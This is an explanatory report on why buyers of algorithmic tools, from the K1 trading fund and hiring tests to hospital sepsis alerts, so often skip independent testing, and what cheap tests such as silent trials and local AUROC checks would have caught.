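Investors sued Zillow in November 2021. Their law firm, Hagens Berman, says they allege that the company falsely promoted improvements to its pricing models while concealing how unpredictable its forecasts were. The case was still undecided when the court stayed it in November 2024.

### K1 and the simulated profits

Zillow had built its own forecasts and could examine them in detail, but Samathur Li Kin-kan, the Hong Kong investor, depended much more on what a seller told him. In March 2017 he met Raffaele Costa, whose firm Tyndaris was about to offer a fund run entirely by a computer system called K1. The system used signs of investors' mood in news and social media to predict the prices of US stock futures, contracts whose value follows a share index.

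Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019), which draws on court filings, reports that Costa showed Li simulations in which K1 earned double-digit returns. Li eventually let K1 manage $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was his own money and the rest was leverage from Citigroup. A 1% loss on the full amount would cost him 10% of his own money.

Such a simulation, called a backtest, applies a trading rule to past prices and calculates what the rule would have earned. The result can be misleading if the developer tries many rules on the same prices and shows investors only the best one, which may have performed best by luck.

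Investors often judge a trading rule by its Sharpe ratio, its average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return varies. Over T years of data, chance alone typically moves the measured annual ratio by about 1 ÷ √T. If a developer tests worthless rules on five years of data, the best of 10 will have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7 on average, the best of 100 about 1.1, and the best of 1,000 about 1.4. *MadEvolve* (2026), a study of trading systems designed with large language models, notes that the maximum for N independent rules keeps growing with N, in proportion to √(ln N).

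*VST* (2026), which describes AI agents that search for trading strategies, gives a real example of how much selection matters. The 20 portfolios selected from 852 candidates had a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71, while the median for all 852 was −0.23. Luck probably does not explain the whole difference, because all 20 had done better during development than the best of 852 worthless portfolios would be expected to do by chance. But an investor who saw only the 0.71 could not have checked this.

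External validation on later data is a less biased test, and it usually gives worse results. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) finds that weak strategies are especially prone to overfitting, so they keep less of their apparent performance on new data. Even a good result on later data may not last if the market then changes.

Skill also takes a long time to detect. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data before an investor can be 99.9% confident that it is better than noise. A system that trades on social media posts cannot have that much data. In 2017, Twitter had 11 years of posts, so a system using them would have needed a ratio of about 1 for the same confidence, even if its developer had tried only one rule.

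### What each side said about K1

K1 began trading in December 2017 and was regularly losing money by February. On the morning of 14 February 2018, it predicted that the S&P 500 share index would rise and ordered $1.5 billion of futures. The index fell after news of higher inflation. The fund's stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses, took effect after a fall of 1.4%, and the fund lost $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours.

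Li's company, VWM, demanded that Tyndaris suspend trading. Tyndaris sued VWM for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, saying that Tyndaris had misrepresented K1. These were some of their competing allegations:

| Issue | Li's side | Tyndaris's side |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-loss | K1 was supposed to set it each day with "deep-learning capability" | Costa had said that humans would set it |
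| Timing of trades | K1 was supposed to trade at the best times of day | Costa had described trading on several signals a day as a later ambition |
| Performance | Costa exaggerated what K1 could do | He did not, and he never guaranteed a profit |

Daniel Mattes, whose company 42.cx developed K1, said he had not designed it to choose stop-losses. "I'm not a trader," he said. K1 produced signals about investors' mood, and Tyndaris decided how to act on them.

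The two sides also disagreed about how thorough the backtesting had been. Simmons & Simmons had read both sides' legal submissions, and its *AI-powered investments* (2019) reports that Tyndaris said K1 had undergone extensive backtesting and live testing. The High Court in London was due to examine what that testing involved, but the parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025). The court therefore never decided whether Tyndaris had misled Li or whether K1's simulated returns were overfitted.

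The losses over ten weeks of trading also could not reliably show whether Li had bought a good strategy or a worthless one. Under standard assumptions, even an excellent strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 would lose money over ten weeks nearly one time in five, and a worthless one about half the time.

A short trial without real money would still have helped Li, because it would have shown him how the system behaved from day to day. The backtest showed double-digit returns but not this daily behavior. K1 placed at most one trade each morning, and on some days it placed none because it found no clear signal. Li could have noticed this within a couple of weeks and asked who set the stop-loss.

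### What the sellers of hiring tests disclosed

Employers often knew even less about the software they used to screen job applicants. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the websites of 18 companies that sold such software in April 2019. The products scored applicants on questionnaires, games or recorded video interviews before an employer decided whom to interview.

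Thirteen of the 18 websites contained no information about validation. HireVue was among these 13 companies, although it advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment". Two other companies said they had validated their tests, a third gave some description of how it had done so, and a fourth presented a small case study. Only Good&Co published several studies, and they covered its psychological tests but not the software that recommended candidates for "culture fit". Raghavan and colleagues used only public information and did not request demonstrations, so the companies may have shown their customers more.

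Bias got much more coverage on the websites, 15 of which mentioned it. US law partly explains the difference. Under federal guidelines, an employer risks a discrimination claim if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a test passes 50 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women, the ratio is 76% and the employer may have to show that the test is valid. If it passes 42 women, the ratio is 84% and the guidelines do not require validation.

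A seller can therefore reduce its customers' legal risk by adjusting a test until it satisfies the four-fifths rule, without showing that the test identifies good employees. Selecting applicants at random would normally satisfy the rule too. Customers could still demand proof that a test works, but Raghavan and colleagues point out that this is then a business decision rather than a legal requirement.

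Six of the companies offered video analysis, which raised particular doubts because research suggested that software may not be able to infer emotions reliably from faces, especially across cultures. Companies that bought facial analysis from another supplier often could not audit it thoroughly. In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had removed facial analysis from its assessments. It said its own research had found that the technique no longer added much to what its software could learn from applicants' words, which an employer could not have worked out from HireVue's website in 2019.

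### The applicants nobody hired

Even an employer that wants to validate a hiring test doesn't find out how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the employer hires the 100 with the highest scores, and 80 of them do well, so the test's positive predictive value is 80%. That is no better than hiring at random if 800 of the 1,000 applicants would have done well, but much better if only 300 would have. Without results for the other 900, the employer cannot tell which is the case or calculate the test's sensitivity or specificity.

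Testing current employees does not solve this. Eight of the 18 companies built their assessments from data on a customer's past and current staff, all of whom had already passed an earlier selection. A model trained on them tends to favour applicants who resemble the people the firm already hires. The labels may also be poor, because managers' performance reviews can be biased.

Supporters of these tests reply that ordinary hiring has the same faults. Interviewers don't find out how rejected applicants would have performed either, and decades of experiments show that employers tend to discriminate against women and ethnic minorities. Raghavan and colleagues take this argument seriously, and acknowledge that many of the companies wanted to offer something fairer. A test with unknown sensitivity could still be better than an interviewer.

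An employer with many similar vacancies could run a randomised trial in which recruiters use the test for some vacancies but not others, then compare how the new employees perform a year later. This would show which method chose better staff, even though nobody would know how the rejected applicants would have done. To learn about them, the employer would have to hire some low-scoring applicants. That might be practical for a call centre that is always recruiting, but not for a firm choosing a finance director.

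Hospitals are better placed than employers to discover their mistakes. When a sepsis alert misses a patient, that patient is usually still on the ward, and staff can find the case in the records if they look. Zillow learned from each resale whether it had paid too much, and K1's losses appeared in Li's account the same day. But when a hiring test rejects a good applicant, that person goes to work somewhere else, and the employer's records show only that someone with a low score was not hired.

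## Why was independent testing so often skipped?

Hospitals usually hold the records they need to test a tool, but many do not use them this way. In *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for one group of patients.

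*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), compares that survey with the next one. By then, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. The table gives the share of those hospitals that reported each kind of check.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, some or few models | 17% | 11% |
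| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, some or few models | 29% | 17% |
| Monitoring after launch, all or most models | not asked | 58% |
| Monitoring after launch, some or few models | not asked | 20% |

Nong's figures are close to the "all or most" rows for 2023, so they apparently leave out hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. Testing became more thorough in 2024, but about three in ten hospitals still did not report checking the accuracy of most of the models they used.

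### What hospitals mean by "evaluated"

Hospitals reported these figures themselves. They were asked what share of their models they or their parent health system had evaluated on their own data, but not who ran the tests, how many patients the tests covered, which label they used, or whether they took place before staff began to rely on the tool. A hospital could truthfully count the sepsis alert as evaluated whether the vendor's engineer had compared it with fifty billing codes or the hospital had repeated the whole Michigan study.

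A hospital group could also test a tool at its largest site and count it as evaluated at all the others, even though Epic's second sepsis model performed quite differently from site to site. A hospital that had checked eight of its ten models would answer "most" when asked how many it had evaluated, even if it had not checked its sepsis alert.

Fifteen percent of hospitals answered "don't know" on accuracy, and 21% did on bias. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. Someone else at the hospital may have run a test, but if so, the result had not reached the person in charge of the software.

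Only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and region. They could not correct for the possibility that hospitals with a testing programme were more likely to reply, so the true rates of testing may be lower.

Less is known about the testing of tools built on large language models, which hospitals have adopted much faster. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 32% of hospitals had such a tool in their record software in 2024. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, put the figure for 2025 at 61%, or 77% counting tools outside the record software. AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. Their results for 2025 do not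 include testing rates.

Everson and colleagues compared how hospitals tested their predictive models with how soon they adopted generative AI. Of the hospitals that consistently did one of the three checks in the table, 61% already used generative AI in 2024. Of those that consistently did all three, only 40% used it, but another 40% planned to start within a year, so the most careful hospitals were slower to adopt it but not opposed to it. Only 28% of the hospitals that did none of the checks consistently used it, perhaps because they lacked the money and staff for either testing or adoption.

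### Software that nobody had to buy

Rigshospitalet tested Watson because it had to decide whether to pay for it. A hospital that already uses Epic's record software can turn on the sepsis alert without making that decision, and Epic says it does not charge for the model. Without a purchase, the hospital has no rival bids to compare and no committee has to approve the spending, so it never reaches the point at which it would usually run a test.

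In 2024, 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had models from their health-record vendor. Among customers of the market leader, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test. Nong's team thought this was because building and testing a model take similar skills.

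The 2024 survey doesn't fully fit this explanation. Of the hospitals that used the market leader's record software, 80% had checked the accuracy of most of their models, compared with 52% of other hospitals. This may be because the leader's customers are larger and richer. Still, it seems that built-in software makes a test easy to skip, and that hospitals with enough staff often run one anyway.

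The vendor and the customer could also each assume that the other had tested the model. After the Michigan results came out, Epic told MedCity News that the study had ignored the analysis and "required fine tuning" that must come before real-world use. By Epic's account, every customer had work to do before switching the model on, but customers received a finished formula with a recommended threshold and a fact sheet. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a July 2021 STAT investigation, says that some hospitals benefited after refining the model, but that this took them at least a year. Few hospitals would commit a year of analysts' time to a free feature.

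### Hospitals without analysts

Many hospitals have no analysts to set aside. The gap between hospitals that belong to a group and those that stand alone widened between the two surveys:

| Checked accuracy of all or most models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a hospital group | 66% | 76% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Critical access hospitals | 59% | 59% |
| All other hospitals | 63% | 74% |

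Critical access hospitals are mostly rural and have about 25 beds at most. In a press release quoted by Fierce Healthcare, Nong said that these hospitals buy models "off the shelf", so the models may have been designed for very different patients. They would therefore benefit most from local testing, but they are the least able to do it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists the other reasons her team suggested for skipping tests: cost, no financial reward for testing, a tendency to underestimate the harm, and a belief that testing isn't required.

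Hiring an analyst would not fully solve the problem, because a small hospital has too few patients. If 25 beds were always full and each patient stayed four days, the hospital would have about 2,300 stays a year. If 3% of those involved sepsis, the hospital would see about 68 cases a year and need nearly three years to collect the 200 suggested for a precise check of calibration. The vendor could well have replaced the model by then. Brown and Davis (2026), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, likewise found that small volumes and poor data quality weaken the evaluation of predictive models in rural areas.

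AI scribes may spread the problem further. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than comparable hospitals to use predictive AI, but found no clear difference for generative AI. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* recommends that buyers run scribes on standardised cases and have experts review the notes, but acknowledges that this may be impossible for most US healthcare organisations outside the major academic centres.

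### Secrecy

Researchers often blame secrecy for the lack of testing. Duke AI Health, summarising STAT's reporting, says that commercial models are hard to evaluate and improve because they are opaque. Its director, Michael Pencina, told STAT that Epic and other developers had "used the environment to their advantage". Epic rejects the charge, saying in a statement on the AI Incident Database that customers can see the formula and can look up accuracy figures and details of the model's training on its UserWeb site.

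Both can be right, since customers could look up information that outside researchers could not. But secrecy does not explain why so few customers tested the model, because a hospital can run a basic test with the tool's scores and its own records. It needs the formula only to explain a bad result.

Secrecy does more damage by stopping one hospital from learning what another has found, and buyers also withhold findings. Rigshospitalet never published its test of Watson. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, did not disclose problems it had found in WISeR, a pilot in which software from six vendors helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent compliance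 demands to four of the six vendors over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and an unfinished website.

In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. The software may simply have passed doubtful cases to people, as a cautious system should. But the vendors earn part of their fee from the savings on denied treatments, so another insurer considering the software would have wanted to see these figures.

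### Taking other buyers as proof

Hospitals can see who has adopted a tool much more easily than who has tested it. Everson and colleagues think imitation is probably one cause of the rapid uptake of generative AI, along with hopes of relieving overworked clinicians and seeing more patients, though they did not measure imitation. A buyer who sees 200 hospitals using an alert may assume that some of them must have checked it. But if each of the 200 made the same assumption about the others, their use of the alert is not evidence that it is accurate.

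IBM could tell buyers that 230 hospitals used Watson for Oncology, but that count left out any hospital that tested the product and decided not to buy it. Each hospital also has a reason to wait for another to do the testing, because the one that tests pays the full cost, while every other customer shares the benefit if it publishes the results.

Accuracy did not matter to some buyers. The Jupiter doctor, for example, admitted that the hospital had bought Watson for marketing. A hospital that wants to look advanced gets that benefit as soon as it announces the purchase, and a test could only undermine the publicity.

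### Payments for adoption

Epic has also paid hospitals to adopt its features. Its Honor Roll programme, launched in 2017, gives grants to customers that follow its recommended practices. STAT found that hospitals that started using Epic's predictive algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, with some payments reaching $1 million. Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* reports that FMOL Health in Louisiana received $755,000 for reaching the top tier, "summa cum laude".

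Epic replied in 2021 that the programme was voluntary. Hospitals that joined had to use a model for detecting sepsis early, but they could get one from another vendor or build their own. Epic's model was free and already installed, while hospitals would have had to spend money and effort on a rival's model before it earned them the same grant. Epic also said that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health and by 7% at Yale after they introduced its model. A hospital could reasonably give weight to these figures, but it would need to know what else had changed at the same time.

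The grants gave hospitals a reason to skip testing, since a hospital that spent a year on a silent trial would presumably wait a year longer for that part of its grant. STAT's reporting does not show that any hospital skipped a test for this reason. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, also saw a problem with Epic boasting about adoption rates that it had partly paid for. Buyers who took those rates as proof that a product worked would be relying on decisions that the grants had influenced.

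### The opioid alert

A drug company's money changed the advice that Practice Fusion's record software gave doctors. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking kickbacks from a large opioid manufacturer. Practice Fusion had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours.

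The alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered a list of treatments that included opioids. According to the Department of Justice, drug companies that sponsored alerts in the software helped choose the guidelines the alerts were based on and the criteria for when they appeared, and in some cases drafted the wording. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards, but they looked like ordinary clinical advice to doctors.

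An opioid manufacturer had paid for the alert. The usual accuracy figures would not have revealed a problem, because the alert followed a rule and could have appeared for exactly the patients its designers intended. A practice could have compared the options the alert listed with the CDC's March 2016 opioid guideline, which advised doctors to start with immediate-release drugs if they used opioids at all. But few small practices would have thought to do so without knowing about the payment.

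### What the law asks of sellers and buyers

A patient might assume that a regulator has checked such software. In the United States, much of it needs no such check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support from the medical device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
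- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads mammograms is therefore a device, while software that lists treatments next to the guidelines supporting them may not be. The last condition relies on the doctor to catch errors. But seeing the reasons for one recommendation does not tell a doctor how often the tool is wrong. A nurse may see that a fast heart rate raised a patient's sepsis score without knowing that, as at Michigan, 88 of every 100 flagged patients do not have sepsis.

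The FDA at first read the exemption narrowly. Under its 2022 guidance, software that alerts staff to a possible stroke or sepsis counted as a device. The agency loosened its guidance in January 2026, and now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Even when the device rules apply, they apply mainly to manufacturers and do not require hospitals to test the software they buy.

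A separate federal rule from 2024 was meant to give buyers better information. From January 2025, vendors of certified record software had to make 31 facts available about each predictive tool they supplied. These included who had built and funded it (including any drug company), which patients it was for, what data it had learned from, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks. The rule did not set a minimum accuracy or require an independent test, so vendors could comply by giving hospitals claims that no outsider had checked.

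These requirements end on 28 December 2026. In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to drop them along with 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the rule ONC finalised in October 2026 removed only 14 criteria but still repealed the AI labels.

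ONC's reasons for the repeal were that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) also argues that lighter rules will give developers more time to work on what hospitals need and bring more competitors into the market. Most of the public comments opposed the repeal. Some pointed out that the labels' main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety, not clinicians on a ward.

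That objection is the stronger argument when it comes to purchasing. A committee deciding whether to turn on a sepsis alert can use a validation summary, even if a doctor in the middle of a shift can't, and with the label the committee didn't have to negotiate for one. Whether the labels led more hospitals to test is unknown, because the 2024 survey closed before vendors had to provide them.

Nonalgorithmic notes that the discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for tools outside the FDA's review. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use. As with hiring tests, the buyer then has a clearer legal reason to check whether a tool treats groups equally than to check whether it works.

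The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to document the systems' accuracy and enable people to oversee them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Makers of hiring software will generally assess their own compliance, so an employer in 2028 may have more documentation from the seller but still no independent test.

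## What would independent testing have caught, and at what cost?

Most of the buyers described could have found the main problem with a fairly small test, often on records they already held. The table lists the cheapest test likely to have exposed each problem.

| Case | Belief at purchase | Error | Cheapest revealing test | Possible before signing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis alert, version 1 | It warns of sepsis early | Much of the score reflected doctors' own suspicion | Compare scores from before treatment with sepsis dated by clinical criteria | There was often nothing to sign, but yes, before launch |
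| MD Anderson's Watson project | The payments would produce a working adviser | Payments did not depend on results | A pilot on current patients before each large payment | No, but the contract could have required it |
| Watson for Oncology | It drew on worldwide evidence | It ranked treatments by one hospital's preferences | Ask who sets the ranking, then compare it with the hospital's own decisions | Yes, and Rigshospitalet did |
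| Care-management score | It finds the patients who most need help | It predicted cost | Count chronic conditions at each level of the score | Yes, if the seller scored past patients |
| Computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography | It finds cancers that radiologists miss | In daily use it added recalls and little else | A large comparison of screening with and without it | No |
| Five radiology tools | Their high reported accuracy would carry over | They did worse on the hospital's own cases | A trial on local cases that two experts label separately | Yes, and the hospital ran one with weaker labels |
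| Zillow Offers | Forecasts were good enough to buy homes in bulk | Forecasts missed market swings in both directions | Track the error on homes already bought and resold | Zillow built the tool itself, but yes, before it expanded |
| K1 trading system | Simulated profits would continue | The simulation did not show how K1 traded day to day | A few weeks of trading without real money | Yes |
| Hiring tests | High scorers make good employees | Most sellers published no evidence of this | Ask for the validation study | Yes, though a trial of the test itself takes a year or more |
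| Practice Fusion's opioid alert | It was ordinary clinical advice | An opioid maker had paid for it | Compare the listed options with the official guideline | Yes, from March 2016 |

These tests look cheaper in hindsight than they would have been at the time. A hospital considering Watson in 2016 did not know whether to worry about the ranking, the drugs available locally or the link to its records, so it would have had to pay to check everything, not just the part that turned out to be wrong. A cheap test of CAD would have misled the buyer, because the problem appeared only when researchers compared many centres in ordinary practice.

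### Twelve days of admissions

A hospital can calculate in advance how many patients it needs for a test of a sepsis alert. An AUROC measured on a sample differs from the true value by chance, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of that difference. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed how to estimate it from the AUROC (A), the number of true cases (m) and the number of non-cases (n):

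SE = √([A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ mn)

Q₁ is the chance that two random true cases both score higher than one random non-case. Q₂ is the chance that one random true case scores higher than two random non-cases. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the exact distribution makes little difference and suggested the simple approximations Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

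Suppose a hospital tests the alert on 1,430 stays and finds sepsis in 100 of them, or 7%, the same rate as at Michigan. If the lower end of Epic's range, 0.76, is correct, then A² is 0.578, Q₁ is 0.613 and Q₂ is 0.656. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.2, 3.5 and 104.7. Dividing their sum by 100 × 1,330 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.029.

If the true AUROC was 0.76, about 95% of tests of 1,430 stays would give a result between 0.70 and 0.82. If it was 0.63, as the Michigan researchers found, about 99 tests in 100 would give a result below 0.70, so the hospital would almost certainly have noticed the shortfall. Michigan had about 120 stays a day, so it would have reached 1,430 in about 12 days. The formula treats every stay as independent, so a hospital whose patients often return would need slightly more stays.

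The Michigan team used 38,455 hospital stays to place the AUROC between 0.62 and 0.64. A buyer who only wants to know whether 0.76 is believable needs less precision and so can test on fewer patients, because halving the standard error takes four times as many.

### Labels and scores

Jercich reports that Epic had 405,000 patient encounters to work with, so sample size was not the obstacle. A hospital that repeated Epic's method on its own patients could have repeated Epic's mistake, and including more patients would have made the result more precise without correcting the error.

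Most of the work is therefore in deciding who had sepsis, and when it began, by a clinical definition. If a nurse or doctor needs 15 minutes to read each record, 1,430 records take about 360 hours, or nine weeks of one person's time. The hospital can read fewer records with little loss of precision, because precision depends mostly on the number of true cases. With 100 sepsis cases and only 300 other patients, the standard error rises from 0.029 to 0.030, and reading the 400 records takes 100 hours.

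But somebody has to find the 100 cases first. A computer search can pick out stays with an order for antibiotics or a culture, and the reviewers can then read those and a random sample of the rest. They need the sample because any sepsis that nobody suspected will be among the rest. If they read only a sample of non-cases, they also have to scale the false alarms back up before calculating the PPV, or it will be too high.

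Software can apply a written definition to every record instead. To test the second Epic model, Wong and colleagues turned the Sepsis-3 definition into rules that software could apply. A patient had to receive at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. The patient's organ-function score also had to worsen by two or more points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. An analyst can reuse such rules each year, but has to match each item to the hospital's own records. Papareddy and colleagues note that large clinical datasets often lack some of the measurements needed for the organ score, and that a simplified version, eSOFA, uses more common ones.

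The hospital also needs all of the tool's scores, with the time of each one. A log of alerts leaves out the patients who never set one off, and the AUROC depends on how the tool ranked them too. The hospital needs the times to exclude scores that came after treatment. If it runs the tool silently, it can record both the scores and the times. Before signing a contract, it has to persuade the seller to score its past patients, which requires a privacy agreement and some of the seller's time. If the seller refuses, perhaps for good reasons, the hospital has only the seller's own figures.

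### Testing in stages

Hospitals that test carefully usually start with past records, because they can reject a tool that does badly there at little cost. They then run a silent trial, launch the tool in part of the organisation, and monitor it for as long as it is in use. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that because randomised trials are expensive, developers should first learn what they can from existing data and a silent trial.

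The Toronto kidney model shows how much a hospital can learn from the second stage. After Kwong and colleagues fixed the image format, the model still flagged about two-thirds of the kidneys that did not need surgery, even though its AUROC had recovered to 0.85, which might have seemed good enough to launch. The team had set the threshold in advance to catch 90% of the kidneys that would need surgery, because missing one could do serious harm. At that threshold, specificity was only 32%, compared with 69% in the original test. Retraining on the newer images raised it to 54% in the next group of infants.

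During the silent period, the team also found that clinicians without training could get a prediction in under a minute. The model caught at least 95% of the kidneys needing surgery in both boys and girls, and on images from each of the three main makes of ultrasound machine. The researchers also asked families what they thought about such a tool being used in their child's care.

A silent trial can be easier to approve than a live one. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities* (2026) describes a chest X-ray tool that NHS hospitals in Britain ran without showing its output to radiologists. Because the trial could not affect patients' care, local managers could approve it as a service evaluation. They used the results to choose the settings and write the safety documents for a later launch. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation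 of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026), an ethics board can usually review a silent study quickly, but must decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Melissa McCradden argues that silent trials should become mandatory for medical AI. She leads Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is writing guidance for them. Requiring the trials without such guidance might achieve little, since some of those her colleagues reviewed measured things that were not clinically useful.

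In 2013, Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, began a limited test of an alert for patients likely to deteriorate within 12 hours. It extended the alert to all 21 of its Northern California hospitals between 2016 and 2019. A regional team of nurses checks each alert before calling the ward, so ward staff see only the ones that seem to need action. Researchers found that 17.7% of patients with the system in place went to intensive care, compared with 20.9% of those without it, and that the average hospital stay was 6.7 days with the system and 7.5 without.

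The gradual rollout made that comparison possible because some hospitals were still working without the alert. If a health system also draws lots to decide which hospitals go first, it has a randomised trial at little extra cost. A single hospital can also randomise a sepsis alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a randomised trial at one hospital in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had an alert, compared with about 60% under usual care.

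Much less is known about the last stage, after a tool is launched. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of this stage in medical AI, found many recommendations for named owners, reporting channels and rules for withdrawing a tool, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models.

### TREWS and the missing control group

The best-known favourable evidence for a sepsis alert comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and five of its hospitals used. When TREWS raises an alert, a doctor or nurse opens a page in the patient's record and enters whether they think the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters over two years. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis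 in 38% of those. TREWS caught 82% of the sepsis cases, far more than the first Epic model caught at Michigan, although the two studies defined and counted cases differently.

The main study of outcomes covered 6,877 sepsis patients whose alert came before they had received antibiotics. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026) report in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower where staff confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for patient differences. The data are compatible with a difference of 1.7 to 5.1 points. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points among patients whom the system also flagged as high-risk, and adds that several of the researchers had disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

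Scientific American wrote that the results "suggest TREWS led to earlier sepsis diagnosis and reduced mortality". The study could not establish that TREWS reduced mortality, because every patient in it had an alert. It compared patients whose alerts staff confirmed quickly with patients whose alerts they confirmed late or not at all, and staff did not choose at random which alerts to answer first.

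An invented example shows how this could produce the same figure even if the alert saved nobody. Suppose 1,000 sepsis patients arrive on well-staffed shifts, where 12% die, and another 1,000 arrive on short-staffed shifts, where 20% die. Staff confirm 80% of the alerts in time on the well-staffed shifts, but only 40% on the short-staffed ones.

| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed in time |
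|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed shifts | 800 patients, 96 deaths | 200 patients, 24 deaths |
| Short-staffed shifts | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| All patients | 1,200 patients, 176 deaths (14.7%) | 800 patients, 144 deaths (18.0%) |

The death rate is 3.3 points lower in the first column, but within each kind of shift it is the same whether or not anyone confirmed the alert. Researchers can adjust for staffing if they recorded it, but not for causes they have no data on, such as how typical a patient's symptoms looked to the nurse. The bias could also make the study understate the benefit, if staff respond fastest to the patients who look most ill.

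Papareddy and colleagues mention a further objection from later critics, that the analysis left out false detections and patients who were already on antibiotics. Those exclusions make sense for testing whether a fast response helps, but they leave out much of the work an alert creates, including the time staff spend on the 62% of evaluated alerts that they did not confirm. Papareddy and colleagues also list an AUROC of 0.97 from the developers' internal data and 0.88 from the live hospitals. TREWS may well save lives, and it has better evidence than most alerts. To find out how many lives it saves, a hospital would still need to compare wards that have it with wards that do not.

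### Does waiting cost lives?

If TREWS reduces mortality by the full 3.3 percentage points, a hospital with 1,000 comparable sepsis patients a year could prevent up to 33 deaths a year by using it. Delaying its use for a three-month silent trial could therefore result in about eight avoidable deaths. This is the best argument for adopting first and testing later, and the possibility that the tool doesn't work does not fully answer it.

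But much of the testing need not delay the launch. The hospital can check past records while it negotiates, and run the tool silently while technicians connect it and staff learn to use it. Where the launch takes years anyway, as at Kaiser Permanente, the hospitals still waiting can serve as the comparison group. Testing may add a delay closer to the 12 days in the earlier calculation, which would result in about one additional death on the same assumptions.

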